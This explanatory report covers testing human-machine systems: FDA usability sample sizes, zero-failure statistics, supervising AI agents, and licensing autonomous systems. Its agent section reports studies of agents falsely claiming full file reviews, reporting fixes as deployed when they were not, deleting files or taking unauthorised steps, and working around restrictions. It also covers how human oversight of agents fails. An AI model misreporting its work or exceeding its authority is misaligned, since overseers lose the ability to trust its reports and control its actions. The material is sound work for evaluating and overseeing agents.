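The FDA considers it most important that participants represent the people who will use the device. It advises manufacturers not to use their own employees as test participants unless all users are necessarily employees, as with some specialised service staff. If the delivery company also built the vehicles, this exception would cover its operators but not the engineers who designed the console.

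Operators who volunteer may be the company's most confident, and managers asked to choose may pick their best. Drawing names at random from the roster would be fairer, as long as the roster includes night staff, temporary staff and the manager who fills in during holidays. The sample should also cover differences that affect the task, such as colour blindness if the console uses red and green. The FDA similarly advises makers of diabetes devices to include people whose diabetes may have damaged their eyesight or sense of touch.

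Participants should receive the same training as real users. FDA regards a test as invalid if participants are trained differently, and where most users will get little or no training, participants should get none. The company should therefore brief its operators as it normally does, and tell the people who play bystanders nothing about how the vehicle works. A trained flagger can help stage a scenario for operators, but can't show how an ordinary flagger would react to the vehicle.

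People also forget what they have learned, so FDA recommends a gap between training and testing. An hour may be enough in some cases, while others need a day or more. Even a day seems too short for an operator who may not see a frozen picture until months after her training.

The release requirement covers the last two hours of a shift, so the company should test people who have worked the earlier hours. It could also test the same operators near the start of a shift to measure how fatigue affects their performance, with half of them doing the early session first so that the effects of practice aren't mistaken for those of fatigue.

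### Why medical-device tests use 15 people

Medical devices have one of the best-established systems for testing people and machines together. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) is the current version of non-binding guidance first published in 2016. Under it, manufacturers identify "critical tasks", in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and watch representative users perform them with the final design in realistic conditions. Nobody helps the participants or asks them to think aloud. Afterwards, interviewers ask about every mistake and near miss to find out which part of the design caused it.

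The 2016 text recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or differ in ways that affect how they use the device, such as nurses and patients at home. The August 2026 revision updated definitions and documentation, but the list of changes reported by the consultancy Research Collective doesn't mention sample size. For the delivery company, the recommendation would mean at least 45 participants: 15 operators, 15 technicians and 15 flaggers.

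The number comes largely from a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, in which 60 people used the same software. Faulkner drew repeated samples from their results to see how many of the known problems each sample would have found:

| People in the sample | Problems found on average | Problems found by the worst sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
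| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Going from 5 people to 15 makes a bad miss much less likely, while doubling the sample to 30 adds only about two percentage points on average. But this was one piece of software, and rarer problems need more people. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of 15 participants will meet it is:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵

With 15 participants, the chance that at least one meets a problem is 96% if it affects one user in five, 54% if it affects one in 20 and only 14% if it affects one in 100. These figures assume that the testers know what share of users the problem affects and that everyone is equally likely to meet it. The FDA says neither is true in practice and calls 15 a practical minimum rather than a statistically correct number.

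FDA also describes the test as mainly qualitative. Its purpose is to find and fix design flaws, not to estimate how often people make mistakes. If 15 people each do a task once without error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 18%. Fifteen operators would therefore be a sensible number for finding problems with the console, but far too few to show that operators release vehicles correctly 95% of the time.

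Manufacturers don't always have to send FDA new test results when they change a device. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) explains a system of three categories that took effect on 1 August 2026. Replacing a drug pump's simple screen with a colour touchscreen calls for a full report with new tests. Improving the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut, without changing the interface, calls for only a short summary. The categories cover what manufacturers submit and don't lower the standard for their own testing. Asking for only a summary seems too lenient in the lesion example, because a more accurate update can make users' results worse even if the interface stays the same, as the game devised by Bansal and colleagues showed.

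### What 300 trials without a failure show

To estimate a failure rate, the company needs more trials. Suppose 20 operators each handle 15 release calls and all 300 decisions are correct and on time. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Testers commonly take the upper bound to be the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

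(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

But trials by the same operator are unlikely to be independent. Someone who misreads one flagger's sign is more likely than her colleagues to misread the next. Statisticians measure this with a within-person correlation, which is 0 if an operator's results are no more alike than those of different people and 1 if each operator always succeeds or always fails. If the correlation were 0.2 and 3% of all trials ended in failure, an operator who had failed once would have about a 22% chance of failing on any other trial.

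The *design effect* estimates how much information the repeated trials lose:

design effect = 1 + (trials per person − 1) × correlation = 1 + 14 × 0.2 = 3.8

effective sample = 300 ÷ 3.8 ≈ 79

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ 79 ≈ 3.8%

The 300 trials are worth about as much as 79 independent ones, and the upper bound is nearly four times as high. It is still below the 5% that the release requirement allows. Adding operators lowers the bound much more than adding trials for the same operators:

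| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Effective sample | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 300 | 79 | 3.8% |
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 88 | 3.4% |
| 40 | 15 | 600 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 167 | 1.8% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |

With only 20 operators, the bound would never fall below 3%, however many trials each of them did.

These figures are approximate, and the company has to assume the correlation, because a test without failures can't show whether failures cluster in certain people. The company could base its assumption on earlier tests in which some operators failed. A correlation of 0.1 would give a bound of 2.4%, and 0.5 would give 8%. The bound also depends on how failure rates vary between operators. If they follow a beta distribution, a common model for such variation, a correlation of 0.2 gives a bound of about 2.2%, so the design effect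 is fairly cautious in this case.

The right bound also depends on which operators the company wants to assess. If these 20 are all of its control-room operators, the 1% bound applies to their average failure rate, provided that practice and fatigue don't make the result of one trial depend on another. The 3.8% bound applies to operators in general, including future hires. Neither bound is much use for judging a particular operator, whose 15 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

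Requiring a perfect score can also be unfair. Operators who succeed 98% of the time comfortably meet the 95% requirement, but they would have only about a 0.2% chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the cautious upper bound on the failure rate from 3.8% to about 6%, above the 5% limit. The company would do better to run a larger test that allows a few failures, and to fix the number of trials and allowed failures in advance. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good enough, it will sometimes pass a system that should fail.

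Tests with injected failures measure how often operators err once something has already gone wrong, so to estimate the overall rate, that result must be multiplied by how often the failure occurs. If operators wrongly release at most 3.8% of vehicles with frozen pictures, and the picture freezes in one call in 2,000, frozen pictures should cause at most about one wrong release in 53,000 calls. With 20 operators each handling 24 calls an hour, that is at most about one every 110 hours. The estimate would be too low if operators in the test expected the picture to freeze.

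## Supervising AI agents that act on computers

The delivery company's vehicles do much the same job every day. Suppose the company also gives an AI agent access to its computers. The agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. A manager types, "Clean up the roadworks records and fix the script that counts late releases," and goes to a meeting. An hour later she finds a changed script, a tidier folder and a report that everything is done.

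The user's instruction left things out, such as which records to keep. She wants the job finished, but she is also the operator who has to check it. The agent may never have stopped to call for help, whereas an autonomous vehicle does so at roadworks. Its mistakes can also look like good work. For example, a script that miscounts late releases still prints a number.

Requirements for agents therefore say a lot about the agent's own conduct. The company might write these four:

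- The agent asks before acting if the instruction leaves out something that would change the result.
- Its final report states what it did and what it did not do.
- It stops when the next step would exceed what the user has authorised.
- It leaves work in which a person can find mistakes in a reasonable time.

Testers can check most of the agent's conduct from a log of its actions, but to check the requirement about finding mistakes, they need people to look for them.

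### Asking when the instruction is unclear

Testers remove information from a task to see whether the agent asks for it. In one example from *AM-Bench* (2026), an agent that had to filter bank transactions asked which company to look for, where to write the output and what format to use.

A test of when agents ask questions should include complete instructions as well as incomplete ones, because an agent that always asked would get a perfect score on incomplete ones alone. *CLEAT* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to ask better questions, uses two measures. The "vague ask rate" is the share of incomplete instructions on which the agent asks. "Judgment accuracy" is the share of all instructions on which the agent correctly chooses whether to ask or go ahead. The trained agent had a vague ask rate of 85.6% and a judgment accuracy of 84%. If half of the instructions were complete,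 an agent that always asked would have a judgment accuracy of only 50%.

Unnecessary questions also take up the user's time. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, agents' performance often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions, while the burden on the user grew. *ClarEval* (2026) therefore marks agents down for redundant questions as well as for missing requirements.

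*SWE-Clar* (2026) also tests what the agent does with the answers. Nine models receive the same 100 software projects with incomplete requirements, question a client and then write the programs. Each model gets a clarification score, based on questions about the requirements, and an implementation score, which is the percentage of projects that pass every acceptance test. With both scores, testers can distinguish an agent that never found out what the client wanted from one that found out and then wrote faulty code.

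### Simulated users

Someone has to answer the agent's questions during a test, but recruiting people for thousands of runs is slow, so many benchmarks use another language model to play the user. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes two well-known examples from 2025. In τ-bench, a simulated customer talks to an agent that has to follow a company's policies while using its tools. In τ²-bench, the simulated customer can also act on the system the agent is working with.

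A simulated user can make a test less reliable. In one case from *UserProxyBench*, the simulated customer gave its phone number before the agent asked for it, so the agent could succeed without doing the part of the job that the task was meant to test. *SWE-Clar* has a different potential weakness. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, the supervisor and the judge, and is also one of the nine models under test, so it may understand its own phrasing more easily than other models do.

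*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start, pushed back less when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded.

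*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's shopping tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Tests with simulated users understated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

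If two agents score 70% and 75%, the choice of simulated user could decide which one looks better. Simulated users are still useful for repeating a test after each update, as long as the simulator stays the same. They are much less suited to testing supervision, because pushing back when something goes wrong is a large part of a supervisor's job.

### Reporting what was and wasn't done

A manager who was in a meeting while an agent worked knows what it did mainly from its report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a software fix as "deployed and healthy". The system had passed a health check, but the check was of the version already in use, not the fix. Testers therefore have to check the report separately from the work.

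Testers also have to give agents credit for admitting failure. If they gave credit only for success, an agent that admitted failure would score no better than one that hid it. *MCAIR* (2026) counts a report as unfaithful if it leads the user to believe that the agent completed a task when it didn't, and counts an honest report of failure as faithful.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on five file-review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service. The files were short enough for every model to take in, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review. A program then listed the files whose contents had reached the agent. A single line that appeared in no other file was enough for a file to count. Another language model compared this list with the agent's report:

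| What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| It missed files and disclosed this | 152 | 13% |
| It missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 19% |
| It missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 36% |

Among the incomplete reviews, 80% were misleading, ranging from 59% to 96% across models. Even if every complete review also claimed to be complete, a claim of completeness would have been true only 47% of the time (366 of 775). Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Newer models have appeared since, so these rates may be out of date.

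After every review, the delivery company could take the list of opened files directly from the log and show the manager which files the agent never opened. The manager couldn't tell from this list whether the agent had understood the files it did open.

### Stopping at the limit of authority

Suppose the agent runs out of disk space while fixing the script. It could delete old camera recordings to make room, but an accident investigator may need them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) uses "overeager" to describe an agent taking a step that helps with the task but that the user never authorised. This is a problem of authorisation rather than ability, since the agent may complete the task perfectly.

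The benchmark in *Overeager Coding Agents* gives agents harmless tasks that they can finish without overstepping, and testers look for anything extra the agents do. In one example, three of four agent products destroyed an old settings file. The benchmark has 500 scenarios and covered about 7,500 runs, according to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). Agents built to ask before continuing overstepped much less often than more permissive ones.

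Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 0% of runs when it was given a sentence stating what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when researchers removed that sentence. The survey suggests that the agent was responding to the sentence instead of working out the limits from the task. Alternatively, the sentence may have given the agent information it couldn't have worked out for itself. Either way, users rarely list what is off limits, so a test that always includes such a sentence will make an agent look safer than it is in ordinary use.

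It can be hard to decide whether an agent's step was out of bounds. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives judges a rubric. The judges sort the agent's actions into types, including requested work, necessary side effects, expansions of the task and destructive shortcuts. They also consider whether the agent disclosed an expansion before or after making it, how easily the user could reverse it, and whether the agent should have asked first. If the user approves an expansion midway through the task, the agent's limits change.

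*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests agents with invented people, accounts and data, so that nobody is harmed if an agent sends money or deletes files. An AI judge reads the record and the final state of the system. In a validation sample, a human agreed with all of the judge's verdicts on whether the agent had completed the task and with 97% of its verdicts on whether the agent had exceeded its authority. The two disagreed where the judge took background information as permission and the human read the instruction more narrowly. The delivery company's managers may disagree in the same way, so the company should settle difficult cases, such as the camera recordings, before it scores any agent.

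In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

### Leaving work that a person can check

An agent can stay within its authority and report honestly, yet still leave its manager with 200 screenshots and no indication of which ones to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its plan, actions and screenshots in a "trace".

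In the first study, participants gave the agent several jobs at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the trace. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Participants' comments are more useful. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

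For the third study, the researchers built an interface organized around requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the original, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 with the original. But they judged only 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface, compared with 35 of 48 with the original. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the original.

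The study had 12 participants, too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still a reason for caution, and the design may help explain it. The researchers marked requirements as met or unmet according to the agent's account, so a requirement the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. A checklist for reviewers should draw on other evidence wherever possible.

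The delivery company could turn "work that a person can check" into a requirement that a trained reviewer find a planted error within five minutes in 90% of cases and reject no more than 10% of correct work. These figures are invented.

### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Under its definition of effective oversight, which came out of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. This definition depends on what the overseer achieves, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists what an overseer must be able to do.

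Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve effective human oversight. The least demanding is handover, in which the person takes over on request. Error detection requires the person to notice bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy also requires the person to leave good output alone. Error detection is especially important with agents, because they usually deliver finished work instead of a request to take over.

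Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people detect an agent's errors. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks missed. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

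The researchers separated three things that people often call oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how well people think they checked the work. Participants rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people visibly do, such as reading the code, running extra tests or questioning the agent.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the defect.

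Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 79% of the failures with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. They had also been active, as this breakdown shows:

| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
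| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Reviewers fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The largest drop was from reviews that checked something to reviews that checked something relevant. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. A company that audited its reviewers by looking for signs of activity would have approved 92% of these reviews.

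Participants who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish the two groups, but typing did. Unexpectedly, participants who fixed the defect spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treats an idle keyboard as a sign of inattention could therefore penalise careful reviewers.

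Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. When the company defines a "trained reviewer", it should probably give skill in the work itself priority over hours spent with the agent.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the group with the intervening task, so this is weak evidence. The success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second. Participants had seen their earlier results by then, and either that or practice may have helped.

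The tasks were short and participants knew they were in a study, so the 39% figure may not apply to real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides evidence from ordinary jobs through interviews with 17 developers, most of whom used coding agents daily. The developers supervised agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the results. They seldom watched it run, perhaps because they had already broken the work into small pieces.

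To save time when reviewing, the developers relied on four rules of thumb. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, that code was correct if it passed the tests, and that a quick look would reveal any problems. They also trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

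Dhanorkar and colleagues don't regard these habits as laziness, because nobody could inspect everything an agent produces. But the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* show how trusting the tests can fail, and the claims of complete file reviews show how an agent's account can differ from its actions. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas seems the riskiest habit, because the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake there. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company, so habits may differ elsewhere.

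### Do agents push people out of the loop?

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. An agent produces plans, tool calls and text faster than anyone can follow. Users who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention to the requests. As they hand over more work, they practise less and lose the skill to spot errors. The paper extends Bainbridge's argument about automation to people who may never have learned to do the work without an agent.

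Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' approval. If tired users approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, training may reward such plans, which are harder to question. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk they have not measured. Their evidence for lost skills includes self-reports and early studies, so it better supports the claim that people struggle to stay attentive than the claim that their skills decline permanently.

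One reply is that clearer explanations, fuller logs and automated checks could restore supervision by directing people's attention to the few decisions that need it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. But they argue that explanations can be wrong or create false trust, and that no interface can prevent reviewers from getting tired or managers from rewarding speed. They also want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people do some work without AI, and plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

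In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people worked faster without becoming clearly more accurate, which supports the researchers' doubts about interfaces. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested other remedies with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or blocked every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed each action. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

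The rules gave the weakest protection, blocking about 40% of the unauthorised actions, 20 percentage points less than approving each action and 14.5 less than automated review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They then approved most of the actions they should have blocked. Of the 148 unauthorised actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133.

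The rules reduced approval requests from 18 to about 11 per person. But five of the 18 actions fell outside all four categories and ran automatically, so participants' choices removed only about two requests each.

Yan's figures imply that automated review blocked roughly 54% of the unauthorised actions, and that people asked to approve each action blocked roughly 60%. Neither rate would be good enough for actions that could do serious harm. The experiment didn't test the combination that Mitchell and colleagues recommend, in which automated checks handle routine matters and people judge the rest. It might do better, but people could also take a passed check as proof that the work is sound, as some participants did in *Looks Fine to Me*. A company that adds a check should therefore tell reviewers what the check doesn't cover, and test them again with it in place.

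### Eight assumptions behind the tests

Agents also make it harder to rely on the test results themselves. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised rigorous testing and oversight. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods could support promises of this kind. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken:

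| Assumption | Why it is weaker for agents |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | An agent makes up its sequence of steps as it goes, so similar requests can lead to very different actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent chooses what to look up, and a page it reads may contain hidden instructions |
| The tools and services it connects to are fixed | It may gain new tools or helper agents after the test |
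| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | An early difference affects every later step |
| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Stored memories can change its behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent sets its own subgoals and may drift from what the user meant |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | When agents work together, each receives whatever another has just produced |
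| A person can supervise the system | The agent may be too opaque, changeable or fast for a person to understand and stop |

These assumptions affect calculations as well as test design. For example, the 1% upper bound from 300 trials without a failure would hold for an agent only if the trials were independent and the agent behaved the same way in service as in the test. An agent that remembers last week's work may behave differently. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can still support narrow claims, such as that an agent is fit for a stated role within stated limits, but not broad claims about a whole system. They inferred most of the weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, and didn't measure how much test results mislead in practice.

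They call the last assumption *supervisability*, which requires an operator to understand the system accurately and to have the awareness, authority and time to intervene before harm occurs. Agents make each of these harder to ensure. Explanations of what an AI system is doing are often incomplete, and an operator's understanding goes out of date as the agent stores memories or changes its plans. Agents that delegate to other agents produce more work to supervise and leave less time to stop a mistake.

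In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent continually reassigns military units while officers approve its recommendations. The faster the agent works, the more decisions each officer has to make, so officers have the least time for each decision when events move fastest. Approval rates rise if the agent improves, but also if officers stop checking its recommendations. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to measure how often officers reject a recommendation and record why.

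Rejection rates alone can mislead, because an officer who rejects recommendations at random may have the same rate as one who picks out the bad ones. Testers need to know which recommendations were wrong, so they usually have to plant some wrong ones.

Richard and colleagues treat supervisability as a property of the operator and the system together. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners found the same kinds of defect much harder to find than advanced programmers did, and the share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A supervisability score for the coding agent would therefore have to specify who was supervising it and what it was doing.

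They assess ways of recovering the other seven assumptions but leave this one open, for two reasons. Measuring it requires experiments with people, which were outside the practices they reviewed. It also requires a stable measure of the agent's performance, since nobody can judge whether an operator relies on the agent too much or too little without knowing how often it is right. They argue that until there are criteria for adequate awareness, time and workload, a promise of human oversight shows only that an operator is present, not that anyone is supervising the system.

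The need for a stable measure makes testing harder, but some testing is still possible. Dissanayake and colleagues controlled which defects participants saw, so they knew what people should have caught. The delivery company could similarly save a set of the agent's finished jobs, plant errors in some of them and have its managers review them all. The results would apply to those managers, that kind of work and that version of the agent, including its tools and stored memory. The company would have to decide in advance which changes would make the results no longer apply, because an agent that keeps learning may differ from the tested version within a week.

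## Competence and licensing

A licence can record what a test result covers and when it stops applying. Drivers and pilots need licences because no examiner can watch everything they will later do alone. Examiners can't watch everything an autonomous system will do either, and several researchers want authorities to examine and license machines much as they do people. Whether that would work depends on what competence means for a machine.

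### What competence means for a machine

Competence differs from performance on a single occasion. A vehicle may get through one set of roadworks by luck, and a competent operator sometimes makes a mistake. Calling a system competent is a prediction about how it will perform in untested cases, and the prediction holds only under the conditions stated in the claim.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) treats competence as a "competence envelope", the region of operating conditions in which both an AI model's predictions and its explanations are reliable enough. As conditions get harder in some direction, the envelope ends where either the predictions or the explanations first stop being reliable enough.

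When a task needs both a vehicle and its operator, the pair is competent only in conditions where both can do their part. Suppose the vehicle can detect a flagger in rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour, but operators can't read the flagger's sign on the screen in rain above 4 millimetres an hour. The pair is then competent only up to 4 millimetres an hour.

Hard conditions can also combine. A vehicle that handles darkness and rain separately may still fail on a wet night, when headlights reflect off the road. If each of four conditions can be easy or hard, there are 16 combinations. Testing the case where all four are easy, and then each hard condition by itself, covers only five of them.

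### The argument for licensing

The most detailed case for licensing comes from Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016), in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. Their argument has five premises:

1. Testers can't try every situation that an autonomous system may meet.
2. An ordinary machine carries out commands, but an autonomous system also commands itself. Testers therefore need grounds for confidence in decisions they haven't seen.
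3. Authorities already face this problem with people. A driving licence reflects enough assurance for its purpose, without proving that the driver will always be safe.
4. The evidence becomes strong enough for some uses before others, so an authority can permit those uses and withhold the rest.
5. Systems change in service, so permission has to depend on continued testing.

They conclude that an authority should license a system for stated missions, in stated environments and in a stated operating mode. Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Strong winds push it off course and make it misjudge its speed, so it may hit trees or buildings. The authority might first license it for light winds over flat terrain. Later licences might add either stronger winds or obstructed terrain, but not both together, and general operations would come last.

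The same applies to operating modes. Testers face different questions about a drone that a person controls closely than about one that flies itself, and they can probably answer them sooner for one mode than for the other. Success in the easier mode can then add to the evidence for the harder one.

Limits like these create new requirements. A licence that restricts a drone to light winds protects people only if a sensor or a person notices when the wind rises and someone then lands the drone. If the operator is responsible for noticing, the test has to include operators.

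Tate and colleagues support each licence with "dependability cases", which extend the assurance case from safety to qualities such as security and effectiveness. For the delivery company, a case might look like this:

- **Claim:** A trained operator and the vehicle will not enter a lane that a flagger has closed.
- **Evidence:** The company has run trials on a closed site, compared simulated and live calls, checked the software that carries out a "hold" command, and kept records from earlier deliveries.
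- **Argument:** The trials covered the kinds of roadworks found in the town, operators behaved similarly in simulated and live calls, and the software can't move the vehicle after a "hold" command.

The argument is easy to neglect. A thousand successful trials would be little evidence for the claim if the flaggers in them were actors who always held their signs still.

Testers also need a standard for judging behaviour, which Tate and colleagues call a "normative oracle". They compare its parts to an answer key, a grader and a score. The standard doesn't have to specify the best action in advance. For example, it may be hard to choose a path through rough ground but easy to see that getting stuck is bad. In the release test, the two supervisors who agree on the correct command for each scene supply the answer key.

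Engineers sometimes build such a check into the machine, but the check can then hide the problem it was meant to reveal. Tate and colleagues describe a Boeing 787 transponder whose software detected misaligned data packets and recovered from them. Nobody set a standard for the recovery routine or monitored it during testing, so the developers didn't know how often the fault occurred or how long recovery took.

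Most of the premises are hard to dispute. The comparison with people is the weakest, because examiners can assume that human candidates share many abilities. Tate and colleagues acknowledged that their framework relied on unfinished research. In 2016, no good method existed for combining licences for parts of a system into a licence for the whole, and requirements were rarely precise enough to judge test results against.

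### Licensing a person and a machine together

A licence often needs to cover a person and a machine together. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, points out that an authority might approve only certain combinations of people and systems. Road licensing already works partly this way, since a car licence doesn't entitle its holder to drive a large lorry, and a roadworthy car isn't necessarily fit for military use off-road.

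Suppose the delivery company tests two software versions with two groups of operators. These invented figures are their rates of correct, timely release decisions, from tests large enough to make chance unimportant:

| | Software version 4 | Software version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators trained on version 4 | 97% | 91% |
| Operators trained on version 5 | 93% | 98% |

If the standard is 95%, the authority should approve two of the four combinations. It couldn't reach that decision by licensing the operators and the software separately, because each group of operators and each software version meets the standard in one combination and fails it in another. If the company installed version 5 overnight without retraining anyone, the morning shift would be working outside its licence.

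Some current plans cover only the driver or only the vehicle. *Passed your driving test?* (Ingram, 2026) reports that the head of the Chinese carmaker XPeng wants customers to pass a test before they can use its autonomous driving features. That could show whether drivers know the system's limits, but not whether they can take over in time. *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (CNA, 2026) reports that China's new rules, which take effect in July 2027, include a mandatory override for deactivating the system. An inspector can check the override without involving a driver. Licensing the driver and vehicle together would also require evidence that drivers use the override when they should.

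### Deriving requirements from human licences

Fisher and colleagues propose a way to find requirements for software that takes over a person's job. Engineers begin with how authorities license people for that job, and then ask four questions. For a van driver's job, the answers might include these:

1. **What does the human licence examine?** Most driving tests cover eyesight, knowledge of the rules and control of the vehicle, according to the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*. Engineers can test sensors and steering in simulation. They can't use a written exam to test the rules, because software could store every answer without being able to apply any of them. They have to stage scenes in which the rules matter.
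2. **What does it assume without examining?** A driver hears a road worker shout or feels a bump under the wheel. Nobody is aboard the delivery vehicle, so the company needs a requirement that the vehicle detect such things and tell the operator.
3. **Which laws apply, and when may a driver break them?** At the roadworks, the vehicle may have to use the wrong side of the road. Engineers have to specify when that is acceptable and who decides.
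4. **What do the controls assume about the person using them?** Designers of a cockpit or a dashboard allow for human hands, reaction times and typical mistakes. When software replaces the person, engineers have to check which of these assumptions still hold.

The method can also remove requirements. An autopilot that works only at cruising altitude doesn't need to show that it can land, even though every human pilot must. Fisher and colleagues also think that examiners don't need to check a machine for some human traits, such as impulsiveness or a large ego.

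They mainly warn about abilities that tests for humans don't check. Examiners don't ask a pilot whether she would notice a wing coming off or whether she would crash on purpose. People who lack such basic knowledge or motives are rare enough that a licensing authority can take both for granted. Engineers have to list each of these abilities for a machine, and the more obvious one seems, the easier it is to leave out.

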